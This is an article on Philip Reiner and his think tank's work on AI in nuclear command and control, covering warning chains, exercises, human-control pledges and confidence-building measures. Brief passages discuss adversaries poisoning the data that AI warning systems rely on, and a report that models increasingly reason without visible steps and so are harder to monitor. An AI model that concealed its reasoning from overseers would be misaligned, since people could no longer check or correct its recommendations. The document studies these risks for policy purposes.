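# Philip Reiner on AI, nuclear command and control, and open-model risk

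## Philip Reiner, his institute and the systems he writes about

Philip Reiner is the chief executive and co-founder of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank that works on the security risks of new technology. He was previously an official on the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He argues that technology now changes faster than governments' crisis plans, and that AI developers and national security officials have to write new plans together. He perhaps sees the widest gap between the two groups on nuclear weapons. Reiner expects nuclear powers to put AI into the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders, and he and his co-authors have proposed voluntary limits, shared norms and better lines of communication to make that safer. He does not oppose the technology itself, and in 2025 he and two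 colleagues described existing nuclear communications as ripe for it.

### Career

Reiner has a bachelor's degree in comparative religions and history from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a master's in international relations and economics from Johns Hopkins, according to *Philip Reiner*, his official biography from the Institute for Security and Technology. He worked for several years in the electronic warfare, remote sensing and vision systems units of the defence contractor Raytheon, and then as a civil servant in the Pentagon's policy office. The biography gives no dates for either job.

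Reiner spent three years on the National Security Council staff, first as Director for Pakistan and then as Senior Advisor for Afghanistan and Pakistan, before he became Senior Director for South Asia, according to The Cipher Brief's *Philip Reiner*. He held that last post by 25 January 2015, the date of a White House (2015) photograph of him with President Obama aboard Air Force One on the way to New Delhi, so he must have joined the staff by about the start of 2012. He was still Senior Director on 4 February 2015, when Haniffa (2015) quoted him about the trip in *US won't use India to contain China*. By 30 March Obama had given the job to Peter Lavoy, as siliconindia reported in *Obama Brings New Leadership At White House For South Asia* (2015), so Reiner's term probably ended that spring. The post covered India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed rivals whose command systems he later wrote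 about.

He later became executive director of Technology for Global Security, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Observer Research Foundation's *Philip Reiner*, a profile from that period, he also worked for an advisory firm, AETOS, and was affiliated with Stanford.

### When IST began

Technology for Global Security and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) are the same organisation, but sources give three different founding years. Its tax return for 2021, reproduced on the nonprofit filings site Siviq, gives 2015 as the year of formation. Cause IQ's directory entry, *Institute for Security and Technology*, also gives 2015 and lists both names under one tax number. *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), the organisation's announcement of its new name, dates its start to four years earlier, which means 2016. An IST press release from 2026 gives 2017.

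The tax record is the best evidence for the legal founding date, 2015. The later years probably mark when the founders thought the work had properly begun, since IST dates its first AI events to 2017 and its gifts that year came to only $188,238. The organisation announced its change of name on 30 July 2020 and held a launch event on 4 August.

IST then grew quickly. Gifts and grants reached $1.46 million in 2021, and total revenue reached $4.4 million in 2022. According to its 2021 return, IST spent about $502,000 that year on internet security, chiefly ransomware, and about $200,000, a fifth of its spending, on its nuclear programme. The nuclear programme included CATALINK, IST's proposed last-resort link between national leaders.

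### How IST works and who pays for it

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) bases its larger public reports on research, surveys, interviews and closed working groups of engineers, former officials, company executives and scholars. For its work on AI in nuclear command, IST held a workshop in April 2025 and then set up working groups. The participants listed in IST's *2025 Annual Report* include the heads of technology companies, a former commander of US Strategic Command (which is responsible for American nuclear forces), a former deputy secretary general of NATO and a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

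IST also runs crisis exercises, and Reiner has drawn his main argument from one of them. In July 2025, in the Rocky Mountains, IST brought leaders of AI companies together with former senior officials and gave AI tools a growing role in the decisions they had to make. The company leaders expected the officials to use the tools and act decisively, but the officials said that the companies were the experts and that the tools were unfamiliar and hard to trust. Reiner wrote in the annual report that the exercise strengthened his conviction that technology had outpaced the old playbooks. Because this is the organiser's account of a single exercise, written for donors, it illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

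Closed groups are useful in a field where much of the detail is secret and serving or recent officials cannot speak freely. But they also make it hard for outside readers to find out who disagreed and over what.

The nuclear work has had private and government funding. Longview Philanthropy supports the present programme, as IST states in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported the earlier project that produced a 2023 study of AI in nuclear command, which Reiner wrote with three co-authors. *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI*, an overview of the institute's AI work, also lists the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as a backer of research on how access to AI models affects their risk, and Google.org as a backer of research on AI in cybersecurity. Reiner is not an author of the two reports on model access, which are by Zoë Brammer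 (2023) and Louie Kangeter (2024).

IST says its way of working keeps it free of government and industry bias. Its 2025 donors included Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all of which build or sell AI models, as well as the German and Swiss foreign ministries and some anonymous donors. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, also gave money. These donors want different things, so it is hard to infer a single slant from the list. Still, IST writes about how companies should release models, and some of those companies help fund it.

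### What it does now

IST has three portfolios: strategic stability, cybersecurity and AI. In September 2026 it created centres for strategic stability and cybersecurity. The Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability is named after William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and George Shultz, a former secretary of state. Its leader is Steven Kelly, formerly of the FBI and the National Security Council. The centre has taken over the work on AI in nuclear command and on CATALINK, along with a project on industrial competition between the United States and China and talks with Chinese counterparts about the risks of advanced AI. It also houses the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a training programme for mid-career security professionals. IST introduced the programme's first 26 members in April 2026 and is taking applications for a 2027 group.

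IST's newest AI project concerns recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines this as a process in which an AI system improves its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects this to happen through many small gains that compound, not a single breakthrough. That is a practical problem because developers and governments have not agreed on which signs should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. IST wants to propose such thresholds and a procedure for when a system crosses one. It announced the project with the Future of Life Institute in August 2026, in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, with an initial grant of $875,000. Krystal Jackson, who came from the University of California, Berkeley,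 leads the work, and Reiner is on the team.

Reiner's public record is broader than AI. Besides co-writing reports, he testified about ransomware before a House subcommittee in July 2021. In *Stopping Digital Thieves* (2021), he called ransomware an international crisis too large for any one organisation. He discussed a nuclear hotline on a podcast in March 2021, and Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, lists him as a contributor. In July 2025 he told *The Economist* that there was still a huge gap in Western understanding of how far China had gone in using AI models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for military and intelligence work.

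### Nuclear command, control and communications

Specialists shorten nuclear command, control and communications to NC3. The term covers the people, procedures and equipment that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can order their use, and NC3 is the means by which the president learns of an attack, weighs a response and gets an order to the forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list five functions:

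- Situation monitoring: watching for signs of attack with satellites, radars and airborne detectors, and keeping track of forces on both sides.
- Planning: preparing possible responses before anyone needs them.
- Decision-making: bringing the president and military commanders together to assess a threat and choose what to do.
- Force direction: sending the order to bombers, submarines and missile crews, who must be able to confirm that it is genuine.
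- Force management: keeping weapons and crews ready, supplied and secure from day to day.

By some estimates, the American nuclear command and control network contains more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department. Much of it dates from the Cold War, and engineers have to replace old parts without switching the whole network off, because a gap in service could make the threat of retaliation less believable. Russia's network is also large and old. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, so China can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan have few command centres and keep them close to the political leadership, which tightens control but raises the worry that one failure or one strike could disable either country's network.

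All of these systems have to meet what specialists call the always/never requirement. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even if an attack has already destroyed part of the network, and must never work otherwise, whether because of an accident, a technical fault, a theft or a forged order. These two demands can conflict. An extra lock or a second confirmation makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to arrive late or not at all. Giving more commanders the power to launch has the opposite effect. A new technology can therefore help meet one demand while making the other harder to meet, which is why it is difficult to judge AI in NC3 by speed or accuracy alone.

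Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, which Saltini and colleagues call the entanglement problem. The same aircraft may be able to carry nuclear or conventional bombs, and the same command post or communications link may handle both kinds of mission. In a conventional war, one country might disable a satellite that its enemy uses to direct troops. If the satellite also relays nuclear orders, the enemy may conclude that the attacker is trying to cut off its nuclear forces before a first strike, even if neither side intended a nuclear threat. Entanglement also makes it hard to separate "nuclear" AI from other military AI, because software installed for conventional operations can end up supplying information to nuclear commanders.

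### Strategic stability

The danger in that example is a loss of strategic stability, the concept for which the Perry-Shultz Center is named and the focus of much of IST's nuclear work. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, define it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. In practice, this means that no nuclear power sees a strong reason to strike first. *The Elusive Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) recounts that during the Cold War the superpowers closely examined how new weapons would affect that balance.

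Trinkunas and Lin doubt that the old assumptions about rationality and deterrence still hold, partly because newer non-nuclear technologies may produce effects that once required a nuclear weapon. A leader who wrongly believes that missiles are on their way, or that the ability to retaliate is about to disappear, may think there is good reason to launch. Mistaken beliefs can therefore undermine stability even when neither side changes its number of weapons, which is why Reiner and his colleagues give so much attention to warning systems and to contact between leaders.

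### Foundation models and model weights

IST's other main line of AI research is on the models themselves. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and alter the model.

A rival that stole the weights would get most of what the developer paid for. The research organisation RAND has proposed five levels of security for weights. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services, and RAND concluded that no one could yet reach it with existing tools. IST set up a task force to work out how to reach it. More than 100 people took part, including security engineers from leading AI companies, and by the end of 2025 they had produced a first draft standard with 43 security controls.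 The draft concentrates on measures that take years to put in place, so that companies that start now could still reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029.

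## How AI could enter nuclear command and control

Reiner and his co-authors expect AI to matter most in three parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Strategic warning uses sensors and analysis to detect a possible attack. Decision support combines information and options and presents them to commanders and leaders. Adaptive targeting updates and reorders targets as new information arrives. Sylvia Mishra, who leads the AI and nuclear project at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), said in IST's *Q&A* (2025) that these parts were chosen because IST expects them to receive the most AI and create the most risk.

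The evidence for that expectation is partly indirect because much of the American system is secret. Saltini and colleagues, in the July 2025 primer that Reiner co-wrote, inferred parts of their account from open sources. They conclude that advanced AI is very probably already being integrated. They cite General Anthony Cotton, who as head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising NC3, and agreements by OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US nuclear weapons agency or its laboratories test their models. The agreements are weak evidence because they concern research and the assessment of nuclear risks. Cotton's testimony is better evidence, but he mostly described what the command wants, which may be well ahead of what it has installed.

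### A launch warning, step by step

Saltini and colleagues use a simplified example of a missile launch to show how the three parts connect. Infrared satellites detect the rocket's heat, radars track the object, and software compares the readings with preset thresholds, such as a ballistic path. In the United States, the system raises an alert only if at least two independent kinds of sensor detect the threat. The alert then goes to a command centre, where officials check it against other sources. AI could search the sensor data for patterns faster than present software.

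Decision-support software next calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and compares the tracks with intelligence files to check whether the alarm is genuine. AI could combine these sources more quickly, simulate how the crisis might develop and suggest courses of action. Analysts verify the results, but they depend on software for much of the calculation because missile flight times are so short.

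Targeting software uses the results of both earlier steps. AI could rank targets by threat, importance and current position, and propose reassigning weapons between targets. Commanders review the changes before any order goes out. After a strike, satellites and aircraft collect data on the damage, and the cycle starts again with that data.

An error at the start could pass through the whole sequence. If warning software misidentified a harmless rocket as an attack, the decision-support software would calculate an arrival time for a strike that was not coming, and that false deadline would leave officials less time to check. The targeting software would then reorder targets in response. An official might take the three matching displays as confirmation, although all three depend on the same mistake.

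The two-sensor rule is the main protection, because a radar that finds nothing should stop the process. But it works only while the two sources stay independent. If a single AI model combined satellite and radar data before anyone compared them, a fault in that model could corrupt both. This risk is inferred from how the parts connect, not from a real accident. Mishra thinks the consequences could be severe, because a faulty reading could give a leader a reason to use nuclear weapons to coerce an enemy, strike first or retaliate.

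### Older tools and newer ones

Parts of this sequence are already automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. According to Saltini and colleagues, American software assesses incoming threats, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, shows leaders their options and writes launch messages once a person has made the decision.

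Much of this software follows fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can therefore test it thoroughly and trace a mistake to its cause. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems. They also describe narrow machine-learning tools, which find patterns in data to do one kind of job, such as recognising mobile launchers in satellite images or predicting when equipment will fail. Pathfinder, a system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to view separately.

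Mishra and Reiner do not always distinguish clearly between rules and learning in their September 2025 primer. They describe expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, as improving with experience, but then recommend them for nuclear command because these systems are deterministic. A system that keeps learning may answer the same question differently next month. It would lose much of the predictability that made it attractive, unless its operators stopped the learning before installing it.

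Newer general-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, and agents built on them can plan and carry out long series of steps with little supervision. Mishra and Reiner expected that within four or five years teams of such agents would combine large intelligence sources in real time and compare several courses of action in seconds. They also listed reasons for delay, including scarce military training data, weak resistance to deliberate deception, poor performance when communications fail, and the slowness of military institutions.

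They left out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and the more capable systems that might follow it. They accepted that such advances could happen and would affect NC3, but wanted the workshop for which they wrote the primer to focus on specialised tools. This was a sensible limit for a description of what is installed now, and probably still is.

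It works less well for the workshop's question, which concerned the next five years. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. In March 2025, the month before the workshop, the figure for mostly software tasks was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Whether or not this counts as general intelligence, such agents no longer fit the primer's category of narrow AI. Mishra and Reiner mention agents in their introduction but catalogue only narrow uses in NC3, so they never work through what a general agent might do inside a warning or targeting system.

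Their glossary describes step-by-step reasoning as making a model's thinking more transparent and easier to verify. This is now less reassuring, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A commander who relied on the written steps might therefore not see how the model reached its recommendation.

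### What AI might improve or make worse

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from different sensors faster, help tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. These are real needs, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train and test such tools on simulations, missile tests and ordinary launches. A filter that rejects more of the doubtful signals will produce fewer false alarms, but it may reject the first signs of a real attack.

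Communications may be a better place to start. The United States sends messages to submerged submarines from very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites, and aircraft can relay orders if an attack destroys command posts on the ground. Saltini and colleagues think AI could find working routes through a damaged or jammed network faster than people could. The need may be growing. Cortino and Murphy argue in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that more states are now willing to disrupt the flow of information for nuclear operations. Software that only chose a route would not help decide whether to launch, but a fault could still delay or lose a genuine order.

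In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire makes a stronger case for AI. He supports limits on AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons but calls "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because the rest of the network needs AI. The worked example shows that the decision is hard to separate from the rest of the network in practice, because software that makes no decisions can still determine what the decision-maker believes.

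The most discussed technical danger is data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data that a system learns from or relies on. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the earlier study that Reiner co-wrote, warns that analysts and policymakers often see only the system's output. They may not know which data produced it or whether someone has altered that data. Even the suspicion of poisoning can help an attacker, since leaders who no longer trust their information may freeze or escalate by mistake.

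AI's speed can help or harm, depending on how governments use the time it saves. If software confirmed a warning two minutes earlier, a president could spend those minutes checking it. Or the armed forces could plan for a faster launch, and rivals could do the same, until everyone had less time to decide than before. Participants in the 2023 study wanted AI to give leaders more time before a decision to look for false alarms and deception, but nothing in the technology ensures that governments would use it that way.

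Mishra is most concerned that more nuclear powers will rush to put AI into NC3 for military advantage, without common standards and with little understanding of how their rivals are doing it. These countries may also use AI for different purposes. Wehsener and colleagues judged that Russia was most interested in guaranteeing retaliation, as with Perimetr, a Soviet-era system that people generally operate but that may be able to automate a retaliatory strike. They thought China was particularly likely to use AI in early warning, because its armed forces have long feared an undetected surprise attack. France and the United Kingdom disclose too little for a firm judgement. American experience may therefore not predict how AI could fail in other countries.

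### The 2023 tabletop exercise

To see how people would handle these problems under some pressure, Wehsener and colleagues held round-table discussions, two workshops and a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. The State Department sponsored the project, and Sandia National Laboratories helped with the research. Participants included senior members of the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office, as well as AI researchers, many from AI safety. They spoke on condition of anonymity.

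Players acted as national security advisers to a leader in a crisis involving four fictional countries. They had to decide whether to develop and deploy AI, and then how to respond when its use appeared to make the crisis worse. The designers added AI in stages:

- Round 1 introduced a first use of AI, and a follow-up round had an adversary match or outdo it.
- Round 2 combined the results into a single stream of data.
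- Round 3 fed that stream into a decision-support system, which then came under attack in another follow-up round.
- Round 4 built targeting into the decision-support system.

Players expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. Some argued that officials know from experience how far to doubt a human source but have no such sense for an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. Players repeatedly asked how the systems had been tested, where the data came from and how they would know if an enemy had poisoned it. Some wanted to go back to the last data set they trusted, if technically possible.

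The players' reactions depended on what the algorithm was for. CasX, an algorithm for limiting casualties, caused little concern, while DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was much more controversial. Some players were willing to leave AI running during the crisis to see how accurate it was, but were not comfortable acting on its output. Technical experts generally preferred to use an algorithm to suggest ideas for people to check, and were warier of using it to confirm what people already suspected. Some players wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems.

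AI researchers and policymakers also caused confusion by using "explainability" differently. Researchers meant technical methods for examining how a model reaches a result, while policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the result to them. An official could ask for an explainable system, receive one in the technical sense and still not understand its warning in a real crisis.

The finding about trust complicates the common fear that people will defer to machines, a tendency called automation bias. Players raised that fear, yet said they would prefer not to defer to machines themselves. Both can be true, because a person may distrust an unfamiliar tool in a discussion but come to rely on it after months of correct answers, particularly with only minutes to decide. Distrust is also dangerous, because it could lead officials to ignore a correct warning. In nuclear command, people's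 trust in a system needs to match its reliability, and the exercise did not measure whether it did.

The exercise also cannot show how a president or a serving warning crew would behave. The players were invited experts discussing fictional countries and imagined tools, and Wehsener and colleagues left the size of the trust gap for later research. They acknowledge that the AI researchers affected the result by knowing which questions to ask. They write that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. Such decision-makers are closer to the people who would be in charge during a real crisis, so the exercise is better evidence of what informed advisers worry about than of what leaders would do.

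### The April 2025 workshop

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) returned to the subject on 10 April 2025 with a one-day workshop in Washington for about 60 people. Attendees included senior military officials and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir, according to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025). Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave opening remarks.

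Reiner helped to design the four imagined futures that the groups discussed, which the organisers published in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*. They varied how much AI the nuclear powers used and how strong the international rules were:

- AI Stability Zone: near-disasters lead almost all nuclear powers to accept common rules. They use AI widely, but not to change or recommend nuclear targets.
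- AI Arms Race: countries install AI quickly, without shared safety standards, and let it update target lists. People supervise in name but struggle to keep up.
- Human-Controlled Stability: countries limit AI to support jobs such as logistics and maintenance, though some quietly continue research in case others break ranks.
- Asymmetric Instability: the United States and China are cautious, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea use AI aggressively and have several false alarms.

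Groups asked what would have to happen by 2030 to produce each future, what could go wrong in it and which safeguards might help. Eight months later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) concluded that stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. It also concluded that the policy, military and technical communities urgently need war games designed for AI in NC3, to test decision-support tools under stress, and that no existing framework can credibly certify or verify AI in military systems, let alone nuclear ones.

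The conclusion about stability should carry the least weight, because the designers had largely built it into the scenarios. Both stable futures have human control and international rules, while both unstable ones have weak human oversight and lack effective rules. Participants could hardly have concluded that human control and rules were unimportant. The point about certification is more useful because it describes a real-world gap, and critics could disprove it by producing a framework that works.

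After the workshop, Reiner said that military purchasing could not keep up with innovation, and that NC3 operators were reluctant to add powerful new tools because they doubted the quality of the data. But he thought AI was "poised to seep into" many nuclear systems over time, including warning, intelligence, planning and the choice of communication routes. The operators' doubts fit what players said in the 2023 exercise, though both accounts come from events that IST organised. If Reiner is right on both points, AI may enter these systems through many small upgrades, without anyone deciding to put it in charge of anything important.

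### IST's work in 2026 and an outside view

IST has since set up four working groups, on competition between states, views outside the United States, technical trends, and norms and governance. They are developing recommendations for the Pentagon, the National Security Council and AI companies, among others. Cortino (2026) reports in *IST at STRATCOM* that IST's nuclear team discussed preliminary findings with practitioners at US Strategic Command's Deterrence Symposium in the summer of 2026.

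Reiner returned to the subject with the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda on a War on the Rocks podcast on 9 September 2026. According to the public notes for the episode, *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (Reiner and Panda, 2026), they covered all nine nuclear-armed states and what happens as AI "races ahead of a nuclear culture built on caution". The programme wrote that phrase, and the recording is for members only, so the notes are evidence of what Reiner discussed more than of any new position.

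Science and technology advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a separate US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, discussed whether fast commercial innovation could undermine a modernisation programme that concentrates on replacing Cold War weapons. They worried that keeping a person in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" for nuclear security (NTI, 2025). The launch example supports their concern, because the person making the final decision can still get it wrong if a mistake made several steps earlier has shaped everything on the screen.

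## Human control of launch decisions and communication between leaders

A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve a decision before a system acts on it. In 2012, the US Defense Department adopted a narrower definition for weapons that requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. The Arms Control Association, in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, contrasts this with a person "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it, and with full automation, which involves no one.

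For nuclear weapons, the phrase can cover three different situations:

- Authorisation: a person has to give the order before anyone can launch.
- Checking: that person, or an adviser, can also test the information behind the order against a source that does not rely on the same software.
- Time: people have long enough to do the checking before they must decide.

A president who approves a launch after two minutes with a single screen has authorised it, but has probably checked nothing.

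### What governments have promised

In their primer, Mishra and Reiner quote US Strategic Command's 2025 promise to Congress that a human would stay in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the warnings and analysis that come before it. But the policy does not specify what the human must be able to do at those earlier stages. Strategic Command also wants AI to "accelerate" human decisions, which could leave less time for checking. Mishra and Reiner ask what would count as responsible oversight but do not answer.

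Six other nuclear powers have made statements of their own, which the Arms Control Association has collected:

| Country | Main statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 nuclear review; May 2026 report | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| United Kingdom | June 2022 AI strategy; August 2022 joint paper | Political control of the weapons; informing and carrying out decisions |
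| France | August 2022 joint paper, noted again in 2026 | Informing and carrying out decisions |
| China | November 2024 statement with the United States; November 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of weapons systems generally |
| Russia | 2026 report | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field |
| India | February 2026 speech | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
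| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution; 2024 Seoul blueprint | Decisions on use; informing and carrying out decisions |

All seven governments on the list promise some form of authorisation, and some also promise human involvement in the information that leads up to it. None promises a minimum time to decide. The list does not include Israel or North Korea.

Governments also disagree about the term "meaningful human control". Pakistan wants every nuclear power to endorse it, while Russia opposes its use in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. Saltini (2023), in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications: P5 Perspectives*, found that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) all accepted the idea of humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far they agreed on what it meant.

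### Reiner's argument

Reiner set out much of his case in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), a podcast interview with Gus Docker. He did not present it as a formal argument, but it has roughly five steps:

1. Leaders have too little time. Reiner recalled a US national security adviser who, decades ago, spoke of having three minutes to understand a warning and take it to the president, who would then have four. He thinks the pressure has grown since.
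2. The parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connect so tightly that people can hardly stop between signal, decision and action. Reiner said that accidents and errors are bound to happen in such systems.
3. Machine learning adds faults that are hard to find. Reiner said that someone could tamper with a model inside a network so complex that even a head of Strategic Command had admitted not really understanding all of it.
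4. People can find ways out of a crisis that software would miss. This is partly an inference. Reiner wanted to keep the "human element" so that leaders could look for ways to de-escalate, but he gave no evidence that people do this better.
5. People should therefore keep the launch decision, and governments should try to give them more time to make it. Reiner favoured both in the interview, but joining them into one conclusion is also an inference.

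The points about time and tight connections are the strongest because they would hold even if the AI were very good. The point about hidden faults depends more on the technology, and Reiner was speaking in October 2022, before the current generation of models. He repeated the concern about newer systems in a February 2025 talk, *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Reiner, 2025). According to the talk's summary, he warned that putting cutting-edge AI into NC3 would create new vulnerabilities and uncertainty, which could raise the risk of nuclear conflict.

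The claim about people is the weakest, because human control would not prevent a leader from choosing to use nuclear weapons. In the same interview, Reiner worried that President Putin might do so if cornered in Ukraine.

Reiner also saw "definite advantages" in machine learning for some parts of NC3. He argued that reliable command systems are stabilising and could let countries keep fewer weapons, since a country that trusts its network needs fewer spare ones. He thought the United States would be almost irresponsible not to explore the technology if China was doing so. This is in tension with his concern about time, because competition is one of the main reasons armed forces want to move faster.

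### A president with one picture

Suppose a president has to decide alone whether to retaliate against incoming missiles. Software has merged the satellite and radar readings into one picture, estimated when the missiles will land and listed three possible responses. The president still has to give the order, so the requirement for human authorisation is met.

Consulting more advisers does little to catch an error if they are all looking at the same merged picture. To check that picture, they would need the separate readings or a source outside the system. As in the earlier launch example, a false arrival time could also leave them too little time to find the mistake.

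Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that a president with little time could receive a list of options devised by algorithms. If waiting is not on the list, a frightened president may not think of it. Kimball also cites a warning from Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that a picture assembled by AI can create false confidence.

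A historical false alarm supports the distinction between authorising and checking. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that on 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, at its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch. His role was to help inform the decision, so a pledge that covered only the launch order would allow a government to replace him with software.

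### Whether the pledge constrains anyone

Critics think leaders have promised only what they would have done anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no political leader would hand a machine the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgement. On this view, the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi was easy to make because neither had considered giving up that decision.

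In his interview, Reiner pointed to a published American proposal for a "dead hand", which would launch automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. He said one almost had to assume that officials were debating such ideas in secret, though he did not know how seriously. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not sign the blueprint on human control that 60 countries endorsed in Seoul in 2024. The White House had earlier said that China refused to make such a commitment. Beijing may have disliked the forum or the wording more than the principle, but it probably still gave something up when it made its promise to Biden two months later.

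The argument about judgement also has a gap. A president's view of an attack will come largely from the warning system, so the president may have no independent opinion for the machine's advice to contradict.

Still, the critics are mostly right about enforcement. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) reports that the United States and China both disclose little about AI's role in NC3, so neither can easily tell whether the other is keeping its word. Wider agreements have also lost support. Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its principles on military AI, and that the United States and China did not.

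Kimball calls the pledge necessary but clearly insufficient, and wants governments to keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems, not use AI to choose nuclear targets, and report regularly to an international group of experts. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 partly addresses these concerns by urging nuclear powers to publish policies that keep AI in NC3 under human control. Kimball's limits would be more useful than another general declaration because an engineer or inspector could at least say what would violate them.

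### Whether AI would warn more reliably

A harder objection is that people make mistakes too and good software might make fewer. Agahi writes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. The 1983 alarm could support this objection, because better software might never have shown Petrov the five missiles. If AI outperformed the people who check it, their involvement could make warnings worse.

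Part of the reply is that very few alarms will be real, however good the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1 per cent. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises this to only about 9 per cent.

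The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. That likelihood is much higher in a severe crisis, so the same alarm is more credible. Estimating the likelihood takes political judgement about what the other side wants, which better sensor software does not provide. AI might one day be good at that too, but the lack of real attacks would again make it hard to test.

A country with submarines at sea can usually still retaliate if it waits too long, but it cannot recall a missile it launched by mistake. So it makes sense to use better software for warnings while keeping a person, and as much time as possible, between the warning and the launch order. Reiner has not put the argument in these terms, but he could probably accept it. He agreed with Docker that automated nuclear systems would need a far lower error rate than self-driving cars.

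### Confidence-building measures

The 2023 study that Reiner co-wrote for the State Department looked for steps that rivals could take without a treaty. Wehsener and colleagues group these confidence-building measures into four kinds:

- Limits on use: countries renounce or restrict AI in certain weapons and military systems, including NC3. A requirement for human involvement in launch decisions belongs here.
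- Standards: governments and companies agree on how to test AI, protect its data and use it responsibly.
- Education and shared knowledge: officials learn more about AI, and governments and companies exchange good practice.
- Communication: countries set up hotlines and crisis teams, or make existing links more secure and reliable.

Limits on use can range from a public statement by one official to an agreement among several nuclear powers. Communication measures can range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a shared hotline on which the American president could reach Russian and Chinese leaders about an incident.

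Wehsener and colleagues saw considerable obstacles to full arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had collapsed, and the major powers were reluctant to restrict a technology whose military value they did not yet know. It was unclear whether an agreement should regulate the technology itself, for example by tracking computer chips, or particular uses of it. Verification is a further obstacle, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not which software a warning centre runs, and an operator could change that software after inspectors left.

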